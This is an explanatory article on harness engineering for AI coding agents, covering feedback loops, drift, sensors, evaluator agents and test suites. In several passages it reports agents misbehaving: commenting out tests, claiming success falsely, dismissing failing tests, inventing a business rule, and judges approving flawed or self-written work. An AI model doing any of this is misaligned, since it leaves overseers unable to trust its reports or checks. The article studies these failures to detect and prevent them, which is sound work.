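# Harness engineering: feedback loops and drift detection for AI agents

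## What harnesses, feedback loops and drift are

An AI agent is a large language model together with the software that lets it act. The model alone takes in text, and sometimes images or sound, and produces text. The software, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and sends the results back so that the model can produce its next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and repair programs.

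Harness engineering means building an agent's harness and revising it as the agent's mistakes come to light. Some mistakes go uncorrected for weeks, so engineers build feedback loops to correct them sooner. In a feedback loop, a program, a second model or a person checks what the agent did, and the result changes what the agent does next. An agent's performance can also decline from one month to the next although nobody meant to change the agent, which engineers call drift. Detecting drift takes repeated measurement, because on any single day a slow decline looks much like ordinary bad luck.

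### The harness around the model

In *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Trivedy (2026) gives the usual definition, "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is every piece of code, configuration and logic outside the model. He includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every request), the tools and their descriptions, file storage, the sandbox (an isolated computer where the agent's code can run without harming anything else), the logic that starts helper agents, and hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set moments. The research survey *Code as Agent Harness*, by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), also lists validators and permission boundaries. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines the harness slightly more narrowly, as code that wraps around the model and controls each call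 to it. The broader definition is better for tracing faults, since a wrong line in an instruction file can spoil an agent's work as thoroughly as a bug in its code.

At each turn the harness sends the model the system prompt, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness must store this history and resend it each time. The model answers with text for the user or with a tool call, a structured request such as "read this file". The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The history has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, and a long session fills it up.

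In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes between the inner and outer harnesses of a coding agent. The inner harness comes with the product and includes the vendor's system prompt and its method of finding relevant code. The outer harness is whatever the team adds for its own project, such as instruction files, tests and hooks. The agent's behavior can therefore change when the vendor alters the inner harness, even if the team has changed nothing.

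### One coding task, from request to score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* contains a small invented task that helps show how the pieces fit together. An agent has to fix a website's login, which lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty.

For example, an agent harness might start a run by sending the model the request, the standing instructions and the list of tools. The model outputs a call to read the files that handle logins, and the harness returns their text. The model then outputs an edit to make the code reject empty passwords, and the harness changes the file. Next, the model outputs a call to run the project's tests. One of them fails, and the harness returns the error message. The model outputs a second edit, and the tests pass. The model then writes that it has fixed the bug and calls no more tools, which ends the loop.

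The evaluation harness is a separate piece of software that measures the agent's performance. It gives the agent its instructions and tools, runs the tasks, records every step, grades the results and adds them up. In this example, it would start the agent on a copy of the website's code and take over again once the agent stopped.

The login repair is one *task*, a single test with fixed inputs and a stated condition for success. A *trial* is one attempt at the task. Evaluators run several trials of each task because a model's output varies from run to run. The *transcript* is the complete record of a trial, including every message, tool call and result. The *outcome* is the state the agent leaves behind. A transcript can end with "I have fixed the bug" when the outcome is that an empty password still lets a visitor in.

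A *grader* is the code, model or person that scores some part of a trial. Anthropic's example attaches several to the login task:

- Two tests try to log in, one with an empty password and one with a missing value (programmers call it null), and pass only if the site refuses both.
- Programs that inspect code without running it look for type errors, style faults and known security weaknesses.
- A check on the security log looks for an entry recording a blocked login.
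- An LLM judge, which is a language model acting as grader, scores the quality of the code against a written rubric.
- A check on the transcript requires that the agent read the login files, used the edit tool and ran the tests.

Anthropic combined all of these in one example for illustration. In practice, the company writes, coding tasks mostly rely on tests for correctness and an LLM judge for quality, and teams add other graders only when they need them. Extra graders can reject a working fix. In this example, an agent that repaired the login through a shell command, without calling the edit tool, would pass both tests but fail the transcript check.

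A grade is therefore evidence about the outcome, and it can be wrong. In one trial Anthropic describes, its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight under an airline's rules. The model failed the test as written because it used a loophole in the policy, but Anthropic judged its solution better for the customer.

An agent's score also depends on both the model and the harness. Kyle (2026), in *Skill Issue*, an essay from the company HumanLayer, cites the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked 33rd when it ran inside Claude Code and 5th inside another harness, give or take about four places. Trivedy reports that his team at LangChain moved a coding agent from the top 30 to the top 5 by changing only the harness. LangChain sells tools for building agents, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Rank is also a coarse measure, since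 a small difference in score can mean a difference of many places when agents have similar scores. Still, it would be odd for the same model to move 28 places if the harness made no difference. So if an evaluation gives the agent different tools or instructions from those its users have, it measures a different agent.

### Where the term "harness engineering" came from

On 5 February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, the programmer behind the terminal application Ghostty, published *My AI Adoption Journey*, a six-step account of his working habits (Hashimoto, 2026). The fifth step is "Engineer the Harness". Whenever he sees an agent make a mistake, he builds something that stops the agent from making it again. For simple mistakes, such as running the wrong command, he adds a line to AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that the harness puts before the model at the start of a session. For others he writes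 a tool, such as a script that takes screenshots or runs a selected set of tests. He wrote that he did not know of an accepted term for this practice and would gladly adopt one if it existed.

Six days later OpenAI published *Harness engineering* (2026), by Ryan Lopopolo, about a million-line software product that Codex wrote entirely. The word "harness" appears only once outside the title, in a mention of evaluation harnesses. In a memo of 17 February, *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) guessed that the title was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto's post, and said the term was two weeks old.

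Credit for coining the term is disputed. Kyle, writing in March, and *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), an essay of 19 April, both credit Trivedy, though both also repeat Hashimoto's rule. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* came out on 10 March, a month after Hashimoto's post, but Kyle also refers to an earlier piece by Trivedy, so those two dates do not settle who used the term first. The term spread over the following months. Fu and colleagues listed "harness engineering" among the keywords of their survey in May, the IEEE Computer Society's podcast released an episode on the subject in July (SE Radio's *Birgitta Boeckeler on Harness Engineering for AI Agents* (2026)), and by October the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues had a section on the harness.

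*Agent Harness Engineering* gives an example of this habit. An agent submits a change in which it has commented out a test, so the test no longer runs, and the engineer accepts the change without noticing. Afterwards, the engineer adds a rule against commenting out tests to the instruction file, sets up a script that searches every new change for markers that disable tests, and has the reviewing agent reject any change that contains a disabled test. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) describes the underlying choice: an engineer who is dissatisfied with a piece of work can correct it or change the harness that produced it. Restoring the test corrects the work, but the agent remains just as likely to comment out a test again.

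The habit is popular, but it is less clear how well it works. Hashimoto says the lines in his file almost completely stopped the behaviours that prompted them, but this is one programmer's impression of one project. Kyle summarises an ETH Zurich study of 138 such instruction files, in which files written by people improved results by only about 4% and files written by language models made results worse. Kyle thinks short files with few conditional rules can still help. But adding a rule for each mistake makes the file long, and every line takes up room in the context window.

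### Four kinds of drift

Drift is an unplanned change in an agent's behaviour away from what its makers intended or last measured. Engineers use the word for at least four different things, and the remedy depends on which one they have.

*Drift within a run* is an agent's departure from its instructions or goal over one long session. A likely cause is context rot, the term Trivedy and others use for the decline in a model's reasoning as its context window fills up. *Agent Harness Engineering* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. An agent that does this can be reliable on short tasks but leave long ones unfinished.

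*Drift between versions* is an unintended change in behavior that follows a deliberate change to the model, the prompt, the settings or the agent harness. OpenAI trained its Codex models with a particular file-editing tool, apply_patch, and Trivedy cites this as a case where changing a tool's logic makes a model perform worse. Kyle adds that the makers of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had to build an apply_patch tool specifically for OpenAI's models, while Claude and others kept the ordinary editing tools. Neither Trivedy nor Kyle gives the size of the effect. The decline that Claude Code users experienced in March and April 2026 is a larger example. The side effect can also be welcome. Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up work early had largely gone in Opus 4.6, and *Agent Harness Engineering* reports that the workarounds built for it no longer did anything.

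*Codebase drift* is the gradual decay of the code that an agent maintains. It can happen even when the model and the harness don't change, because the agent copies from its own earlier output. Lopopolo reports that Codex copied the patterns it found in the project, including poor ones. His team at first spent every Friday cleaning up. It later wrote its preferences down as mechanical rules and set background agents to search for violations and propose fixes.

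*Measurement drift* is a change in the tests, the graders or the test environment that looks like a change in the agent. The nearest documented case is a defect that Anthropic describes in Terminal-Bench. A task asked the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked for the script in one particular place, so a competent agent could fail. This defect was constant, so it wasn't drift, but it would have been if someone had added the assumption about the location between two rounds of testing, because the score would have fallen even though the agent hadn't changed.

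An ordinary test suite will miss some of these kinds of drift. Suppose that the agent passed the login task in nine out of ten trials in March and six out of ten in April. Drift between versions, measurement drift or chance could explain the fall. Codebase drift could not if the evaluation harness starts every trial from the same stored copy of the website, because codebase drift happens in the live code, which the test never touches. Drift within a run would hardly show either, because the login repair takes only a few tool calls. Codebase drift and drift within a run could therefore both be serious while the score on this task stays steady.

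### Loops by speed, and the parts of correction delay

Correction delay is the time from an agent's mistake to a working correction. It has four parts: noticing the mistake, finding its cause, fixing it, and releasing the fix wherever the mistake is doing damage. These parts can differ greatly in length. For example, a mistake may go unnoticed for three weeks and then need only a one-line fix that takes a minute to write.

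Morris describes software development as nested loops, with writing and testing code innermost and delivering working software outermost. Suppose the agent's login fix rejects an empty password but still accepts a request that omits the password altogether. How much harm and rework this mistake causes depends on which loop catches it.

The fastest loop is a single tool call. If the harness runs a type checker after every edit, the checker may report within seconds that the new code does not handle a missing value. The error message gives the line, and the agent edits it. The fix needs no release because the code has not left the agent's workspace. The four parts of the delay take perhaps a minute in total.

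The next loop runs at the end of the task. Kyle gives an example of a hook that runs a code formatter and type checks each time the agent stops. The script produces no output if everything passes, but sends any errors back to the agent, which then has to keep working. How long this loop takes depends on the task. Most of Hashimoto's runs finished in under half an hour, but Lopopolo's team regularly saw Codex work on one task for more than six hours. In a run that long, a mistake in the first hour can affect all the work that follows.

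When an agent submits a code change, the project's full test suite can run, and a person or another agent can review the change. Böckeler divides a harness into guides, which steer the agent beforehand, and sensors, which check what it did. She recommends running the fast sensors before the change joins the shared code and the more resource-intensive ones afterwards, because problems are easier to fix when found early. Lopopolo's team lets most changes through with few blocking checks, reasoning that when agents produce so much code, correcting mistakes takes little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work. He adds that this would be irresponsible for a team with low output. The approach also depends on somebody correcting mistakes soon after they enter the shared code.

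Feedback at release is slower still. Before releasing a new version to everyone, a team can run its evaluation suite and then give the version to a small share of users. If the missing-password fault turns up at this point, several later changes may already depend on the faulty code, and the team has to work out which change caused the fault.

The slowest loop runs over weeks of use and draws on customer complaints, error rates, searches of the code for decay, and samples of the agent's answers. Noticing a problem is usually the longest step in this loop. Users don't complain about a login that lets them in, so this fault might well go unnoticed until an attacker found it.

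### How uncorrected faults add up

Suppose an agent makes 40 code changes a day and 5% of them are faulty, which adds 2 faults a day. Lopopolo reports 3.5 merged changes per engineer per day, so 40 would be the output of eleven or twelve engineers working as his team did. If nobody corrects the faults, there are 2 after one day and 28 after fourteen. If a team corrects every fault after a fixed delay, about 2 faults are present at any time when the delay is one day, and about 28 when it is fourteen days.

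Now let the agent copy the faults it finds, as Codex copied poor patterns, at a rate that by itself would double their number every week. If *a* is the number of fresh faults a day, *r* the copying rate and *N* the number of faults present, then *N* grows by *a* + *rN* a day. Starting from none, this gives

N(t) = (a/r)(e^(rt) − 1), with a = 2 and r = ln 2/7 ≈ 0.099.

| Days without correction | Faults, no copying | Faults, with copying |
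|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 14 | 20 |
| 14 | 28 | 61 |
| 28 | 56 | 303 |

Copying makes almost no difference on the first day, but by the fourteenth it has more than doubled the total number of faults, and the code is gaining 8 a day instead of 2.

Copying also changes the effect of a fixed delay. Suppose the team corrects every fault exactly *D* days after it appears. Each fault then produces *rD* copies on average before the team removes it. If *rD* is below one, the total settles at aD/(1 − rD), which is about 2 faults for a delay of one day and about 46 for a delay of seven. If *D* exceeds 1/*r*, here about ten days, each fault produces more than one copy on average, and the total keeps rising even though the team eventually corrects every fault. Lopopolo compares such debt to a high-interest loan and prefers to pay it down daily. The arithmetic supports this as long as copying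 is fast compared with correction.

The model is crude. It counts faults without measuring their harm. Most of the 61 might be clumsy code that no user ever notices, while a single hole in the login could expose every account. The exponential growth also cannot last. If each change adds at most one fault, the formula implies more than 40 faulty changes a day soon after day 30, which is more changes than the agent makes. The formula also treats each copy as a separate job, although copies resemble one another, so one search may find dozens of them and one script may repair them all. The model leaves out old faults that the agent repairs in passing, and the possibility that messy code raises the chance of a fresh mistake above 5%. The conclusions depend most on *r*, which has the least evidence behind it. Lopopolo reports that the copying happened and that it took up his team's Fridays, but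 he gives no rate.

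## Checks that let an agent correct its work during a task

The fastest feedback loops run while the agent is working on a task. They depend on sensors to detect the agent's mistakes, and guides can make those mistakes less likely.

### Guides and sensors

In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler also sorts guides and sensors by what runs them. Computational ones are ordinary programs that finish in milliseconds or seconds and give reliable results. Inferential ones use a language model to interpret text or code. They are slower, cost more and may give a different answer when run again on the same code, but they can handle questions that no fixed rule covers, such as whether two differently written functions do the same job.

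| | Computational | Inferential |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | A tool that rewrites outdated code across a whole project | Coding conventions in AGENTS.md |
| Sensor | Type checkers, tests, and linters (programs that search code for rule violations without running it) | Review of a change by a model |

Böckeler argues that neither guides nor sensors work well alone. With only guides, nobody finds out whether the agent followed the rules, and with only sensors, the agent keeps making and repairing the same mistakes. In the login example, a line in AGENTS.md about missing passwords makes a correct first attempt more likely, and a type checker can catch the mistake when the agent overlooks that line. Without the checker, the mistake could reach users, whereas leaving out the line only adds a turn for each repair. So I expect a missing guide to do less harm than a missing sensor, provided the sensor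 is reliable.

Böckeler told SE Radio that where to place a check depends mostly on how long it takes and how much computing it uses. If an agent makes 40 edits during a task, running a three-second type check after each one adds two minutes. A three-minute model review after each edit would add two hours, so it belongs at the end of the task. Böckeler would run linters, fast tests and a basic model review before the agent commits a change to the project's history. Broader model reviews can wait until the change has been merged into the shared code, as can mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to the code to see whether the tests fail. Searches for unused code or outdated libraries can run on a schedule because they aren't tied to a single change.

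### One correction, step by step

Böckeler's follow-up article, *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), illustrates how a correction works with a rule from her application. The application keeps code that talks to outside services, such as Google Chat, in a folder called clients, and code that coordinates those calls in a folder called services. The rule allows files in services to import code from clients, but not the reverse. Böckeler and an agent wrote it for dependency-cruiser, a program that checks which files import code from which others.

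A correction under this rule might go as follows:

1. The agent edits a file in the clients folder and imports a function from the services folder.
2. The harness runs dependency-cruiser, which finds the forbidden import and reports an error.
3. The error message gives the broken rule and a one-line summary of which layers may use which. The harness returns this message to the agent.
4. The agent moves the coordinating code into the services folder and removes the import.
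5. The harness runs the check again. It passes, and the agent continues without a person having to intervene.

Böckeler reports that the agent broke her dependency rules a handful of times after she introduced them, then used the error messages to correct itself. The summary of the layers matters because an agent can usually clear an error in more than one way. An agent told only that the import was forbidden might copy the function into the clients folder, which would pass the check but leave the project with two copies of it. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI also writes repair instructions into the error messages of its custom linters.

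Some indirect evidence indicates that detailed messages help. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave coding agents requests taken from the histories of open-source projects and checked the results with hidden tests. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, repaired about 30% of their failures in one round and 54–59% after eight when told only that verification had failed. One round that named the failing tests repaired about as many failures as three rounds that didn't. Test names give less detail than full repair instructions, but the result suggests that a specific message saves several attempts.

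Some rules take judgement to apply. Böckeler limits the length of functions, but a long list of test data may be fine. Her message for this rule asks the agent to consider splitting the function and allows it to raise the limit slightly if a split would not help. The rule applies again if the function grows past the new limit. She starts her own review with these exceptions, where the agent used its discretion. She trusts the agent less with security warnings. She recalls, but is not certain, that her message for those asks it to report back to her.

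An agent may also use such an exception too freely. Böckeler noticed that her agent often raised the limit on cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a piece of code, although it suggested good improvements when she pressed it. She later discovered that she had written no repair guidance for this rule, so the agent had no instruction to raise the limit only rarely. She hadn't planned this as an experiment, but she saw the problem only with this rule.

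### What Böckeler's sensors found

The application was an internal dashboard that analyses activity in chat spaces. Böckeler had AI rebuild it from scratch, with hardly any guides about code quality, to see how much sensors alone would help. The sensors included a type checker, linters, a security scanner, dependency rules, tests and mutation testing. Thoughtworks, her employer, reports that an agent with sensors improved quality over time, for instance by increasing test coverage, but gives no figures.

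The computational sensors impressed Böckeler most within single files and functions, but did worse on the structure of the whole program. She gave Claude Opus 4.7 data on which files used which others, and it criticised two of her deliberate design choices. A review using detailed instructions by Vlad Khononov, author of a book on the subject, found more serious problems. Three parts of the backend contained nearly identical code, and one page had its own version of something two other pages shared. Some code for checking users' identity was placed where a developer could easily miss it. A second run of the review found an issue the first missed, so a single clean review by a model is weak evidence that the code is sound.

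Mutation testing exposed a fault in the tests. They ran every statement in one file (100% statement coverage) but missed 13 of the deliberate changes made to it, because a broad test of the application ran the code without checking most of its output. Judged by coverage alone, the file would have seemed well tested.

Sensors can also conflict. The limits on length led the agent to split parts of the web interface into ever smaller pieces, until some were passing along eight or ten values they did not use. Böckeler worries that an agent with many sensors could go back and forth between conflicting rules, or make needless changes to satisfy rules that don't matter in that case. Her evidence comes from one small application, and she doesn't report how many bugs reached users or how much time the sensors saved.

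### OpenAI's experiment

Lopopolo's team tried the same approach on a much larger scale. It started with an empty repository in late August 2025, and Codex wrote the product, tests, documentation and internal tools. Over the next five months the team merged roughly 1,500 changes to reach its million lines. Three engineers directed Codex at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product, as did some outside testers.

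These figures imply about 670 lines per merged change. At the reported 3.5 changes per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read about 2,300 lines a day to review everything, and probably more, since the total excludes code that Codex later deleted. Lopopolo writes that people may review changes but don't have to. Codex reviews its own work, requests reviews from other agents and revises the change until those agents have no more objections.

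Testing by people became the bottleneck, so the team gave Codex access to the running application. For each change, Codex can start a separate copy of the application, operate it through a browser and take screenshots. It can also search that copy's logs and performance measurements. An engineer can therefore ask for something measurable, such as a service that starts in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can check the result itself. Lopopolo says Codex can now reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, fix it and record a second video showing that the fix works.

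The team also restricted how parts of the program could depend on one another. Within each business area, code belongs to one of six layers, from data types at the bottom to the user interface at the top, and dependencies may run in only one direction. Code in each area uses shared functions such as login through a single interface. Custom linters and structural tests enforce these rules, but Codex has considerable freedom within them. For example, it must check the format of incoming data but may choose how.

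At first the team put all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md file, which crowded the context window and went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points Codex to a folder of design documents, plans and specifications. Linters check that these documents are up to date and properly linked, and an agent that runs regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code. When written guidance isn't enough, the team turns the rule into code.

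The result is striking, but OpenAI is reporting on its own product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody wrote the same product by hand for comparison. He gives no defect rate, and the team introduced many practices together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. He warns against assuming that the results will generalise to projects without a similar investment in structure and tools. The team could also build its structure from the first day. Böckeler points out that a harness is hardest to build in old codebases with many accumulated problems, which need one most.

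### Cleaning up codebase drift

The layering rules did not stop Codex from copying poor patterns. The team replaced its Friday clean-ups with mechanical rules. Under one rule, Codex should use shared utility code instead of writing new helper functions that duplicate it. Under another, it must not guess the format of data and has to check the format or use a typed library. Background agents enforce these rules, propose repairs, and update a quality grade for each area of the code. Lopopolo says that a person can review most of the repairs in under a minute, after which they merge automatically.

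Böckeler does something similar on a smaller scale. About once a week she has a model review her application's structure, security and outside libraries, and she told SE Radio that maintenance now takes her about half an hour a week.

It is less clear how much clean-up improves an agent's later work. *CodeHealth as a Prerequisite and Compass for Coding Agents* reports that when models tried to make Python files more maintainable, all of them broke tests less often in files with higher CodeHealth, a code-quality score. But they also found less to fix in those files and made more cosmetic changes. Small changes are less likely to break tests, which weakens the result as evidence for clean-up.

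Cuadron and Gupta compared agents that built on human code with agents that built on agent-written code that had passed hidden tests. On average, the agents working from agent-written code succeeded on the next request only about one percentage point less often, so code doesn't seem to become a bad foundation just because an agent wrote it. But the projects were mostly small, and the sequences ran to 20 requests, whereas Lopopolo's team merged about 1,500 changes. A slow decline in structure might easily not show up over 20 requests.

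### Separate evaluator agents

A harness can include an evaluator agent, which is an LLM judge with its own tools, to check things that linters can't, such as whether a game is playable. *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by an engineer at Anthropic, describes a harness with three agents. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator tests it.

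In the first version, the generator and evaluator had to agree before each stage on what the finished work should do. For one stage of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria. When the generator finished, the evaluator clicked through the running program in a browser as a user would, then graded its depth, functionality, visual design and code. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the generator received a detailed account of the faults.

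The engineer gave the same one-sentence request for a game maker to this harness and to a single agent. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games did not respond to the player. The harness produced a game that worked, although it had odd physics and a wall the player couldn't get past. The harness also cost more than 20 times as much to run; Nextpoint's *Article Review* gives the costs as $200 for the harness and $9 for the single agent.

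The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluator. The planner had expanded the request into 16 features, so the generator worked from a far more detailed specification, and each approach was run only once. The evaluator's findings are more direct evidence of its effect. In a later run, which built a music production program for $124, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the recording button did not capture microphone sound.

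Building a useful evaluator took several rounds. Early on, Claude would find a problem, convince itself the problem was minor and approve the program anyway. The engineer read the evaluator's logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Even then, it missed some bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly. With Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, the engineer moved the evaluator to the end of the run and found it unnecessary for tasks the generator could already do reliably, but still helpful for harder ones.

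### Whether models judge their own work too kindly

The Anthropic engineer separated the evaluator from the generator because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. Several studies support this. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that all three models tested overestimated their success rates, which were actually between 22% and 35%.

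Overconfidence alone doesn't show that a model favours its own work, since the model might overrate everyone's. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested for favouritism more directly by varying where a code change appeared in the conversation. In one condition, the model saw the change in the user's message in a new conversation. In another, the change appeared as the model's own previous answer. In a third, the model wrote and rated the change in the same answer.

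A model rated a randomly chosen correct change higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% when the change was in its previous answer, and 89% when the change was in the same answer as the rating. Ratings were more generous in the last two cases, and they rose most for incorrect changes. Telling the model that it had written the change had little effect, and longer reasoning did not consistently help. A harness can therefore reduce this bias simply by requesting the review in a new conversation.

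That may not be enough if the reviewer belongs to the same model family as the agent. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of LLM judges, found that most judges favoured responses from their own model or family more than people and unrelated models favoured the same responses. The benchmark covers written responses rather than code changes, so the effect on code review could differ.

Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't necessarily make the review accurate. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 implementations, half of them correct. The models could write and run tests, but they were right only 53% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The GPT models were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

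This result is much worse than the 99% in the study by Khullar and colleagues, and I think the main reason is probably the choice of errors. Cuadron and Gupta used wrong implementations that an agent had already submitted as complete, usually after its own tests had passed, so the more obvious mistakes had probably already been fixed. Their setup resembles an end-of-task review more closely than Khullar's does. Anthropic's evaluator might do better because an engineer tuned its instructions and it worked from agreed criteria, but Anthropic gives no accuracy figure for it.

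Adding reviewers helps only if they bring new evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes three agents that agreed a job was done when it wasn't, because all three had relied on the same failed attempt. It recommends testing the work directly. For the login repair, this would mean sending the website a request with no password and checking whether the site rejects it.

### Faults that pass the checks

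Böckeler doubts that either kind of sensor can reliably catch a misread instruction, a misdiagnosed problem or an unnecessary feature. Suppose a user reports that people can log in without a password, and the agent assumes the fault is in the login form. The agent makes the form reject empty passwords and writes tests for the form, which pass. If the fault was in the server, an attacker can still get in by contacting the server directly. The linter and the type checker find no errors, because the code is well written even though it fixes the wrong problem.

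Tests written by the agent are particularly weak evidence that its code is correct, since the agent can build the same misunderstanding into both. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten coding agents 73 tasks in which each stage extended a feature built in the stage before. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, the work passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% over all stages, so the agent's test results were of very little use in predicting whether the work was correct.

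Wang and colleagues looked more closely at 60 stages where the agent had tried to test every requirement and its tests had passed, yet the work was wrong. The agent had enough information in all 60. In 34, the specification explicitly stated the first requirement the agent got wrong, and in the other 26, that requirement followed from the specification or the existing code.

Agents also dismissed useful warnings. In 367 stages the agent's last test failed, and in 321 of these the agent claimed that the failure was unrelated or already existed. The agent ran the same test on the original code to check this in only 23 cases. A harness could run that comparison automatically instead of relying on the agent's opinion.

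The gap is wider where the environment gives little feedback about the user's real goal. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes agents working with business-management software. The software rejected malformed data but accepted poor decisions and breaches of company policy. The agents almost always reported success. One had invented a rule that damaged LED boards must be stored in a fridge and had written working code to enforce it.

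The most promising remedy is to check behaviour against something the agent did not write. Some of Böckeler's colleagues have people approve examples of inputs and expected outputs, which are easier to read than test code. She says this works well in some areas but isn't a general solution. A regression suite can protect behaviour that already works, but it won't contain the right test for a new feature until somebody adds it.

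Datadog, which sells monitoring software, was able to check an agent's work against an existing product. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes how the agent wrote a replacement for the database Redis in a few hours. The replacement passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong, including error messages that differed from those of Redis. The team added a simple model of the correct behaviour and compared every response with it, then added simulations that deliberately caused network and disk faults. In a second project, a message-streaming system, similar simulations exposed a bug that could lose data after a disk error, which unit tests would not have caught. People still had to define what the system must guarantee. Keles and colleagues estimate that this approach takes two to three times the mental effort of writing the code, and they acknowledge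 that an incomplete set of guarantees can create false confidence.

Most new features have no existing product to copy, but even a crude outside check can help. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents sequences of 20 requests and never told them whether their work was correct. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the sequences, partly because a request was about twice as likely to fail when earlier work was broken. When agents were told once that verification had failed and given one chance to repair the work, they completed 59% of the sequences. But the repairs also added 3 to 9 percentage points to the share of sequences in which earlier features broke.

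## Building a test suite that runs on every change

A team that shortens AGENTS.md, rewrites a tool or switches models needs to know whether the agent has become better or worse. Checks during a task can't show this because they cover only one piece of work, so the team needs a fixed set of tasks that it can run before and after each change.

Anthropic set out a procedure for building such a suite in January 2026, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Its main steps are:

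1. Collect 20 to 50 tasks from real failures.
2. Write each task so that two experts would independently agree on whether an attempt passes.
3. Make a reference solution, a known working answer that passes every grader.
4. Include cases where the behaviour under test should not occur.
5. Start every trial from a clean environment.
6. Choose the graders.
7. Read transcripts to see whether the grades are fair.
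8. Move tasks that the agent has mastered into a regression suite.

The running example is an agent that fixes a website's login and says the job is done without having run the project's tests.

### Collecting tasks from real failures

Agents falsely claim success often enough to make it worth testing for. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports that agents wrote in real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after a user objected, 69% overstated success. Resolving such a case took 4.3 more user turns on average and about 13 minutes of agent time.

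*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, describes a typical case. A developer asked an agent to go through a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database lacked the column for it.

An agent can make a false claim because it skipped the tests or because it ran tests that missed the fault. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents, and six of their final reports contradicted the record. In four of the six, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record, so the claims of success are the ones to check.

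Anthropic suggests drawing tasks from the bug tracker, the support queue and the team's existing pre-release manual checks, starting with the failures that hurt users most. A few dozen tasks are enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which take fewer trials to detect than small ones. For a single skill (a packaged set of instructions for one kind of job), OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* recommends 10 to 20 prompts.

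Companies give different advice on when to start building a test suite. Anthropic warns that a suite gets harder to build the longer a team waits. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) see no point in running evaluations until the agent can do routine work on its own codebase. Anthropic's practice was closer to Google's advice, since the Claude Code team relied on feedback from employees and users before it had evaluations. A team can save failures from the first day without running them as tests. OpenAI treats every manual correction as a candidate for a future test, which takes almost no effort and keeps a record of the failure.

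### Writing the task and its opposite

For the login failure, the team stores a copy of the website's code from before the repair. The prompt is to fix a login that accepts an empty or missing password. Under AGENTS.md, the agent must run `make test` in the project folder before reporting a code change as finished, but must not run it just to answer a question, because it takes ten minutes.

Without the first instruction, two experts might well disagree, with one failing an agent that skipped the tests and the other passing it because the login works. Anthropic's rule is that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. It cites several tasks from the evaluation organisation METR that told agents to reach a stated score, although the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

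The grader also has to know whether the agent claimed to be finished. Interpreting its closing message would be unreliable, so the harness can make the agent end each session with one of two tool calls, `task_complete` or `escalate_to_human`. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses these same two endings. The assertion is then short:

```
last_edit = time of the last change to a source file
good_runs = commands in the harness log where
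              the command is exactly "make test"
              and it ran in the project folder
              and it started after last_edit
              and its exit code was 0

assert the agent ended with task_complete
assert good_runs is not empty
```

An exit code is the number a program returns when it stops, and 0 means success. A test run from before the last edit doesn't show whether the final code works. Matching the exact command matters because `make test || true` returns 0 even when every test fails. *Knowing When to Stop* uses a similar definition. It requires a successful run in the task's real folder, excludes tests the agent wrote, and checks how the command was put together. OpenAI's sample check for `npm install` is looser. It searches for those words in any command that started or finished, so it would count a failed installation.

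Even the strict version doesn't prove that the login works. The project's tests may never send an empty password, so the task also needs the two hidden login tests from Anthropic's example. The agent could also make the run pass by deleting a test. An example in Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* guards against this by checking that the agent removed no lines from the existing tests.

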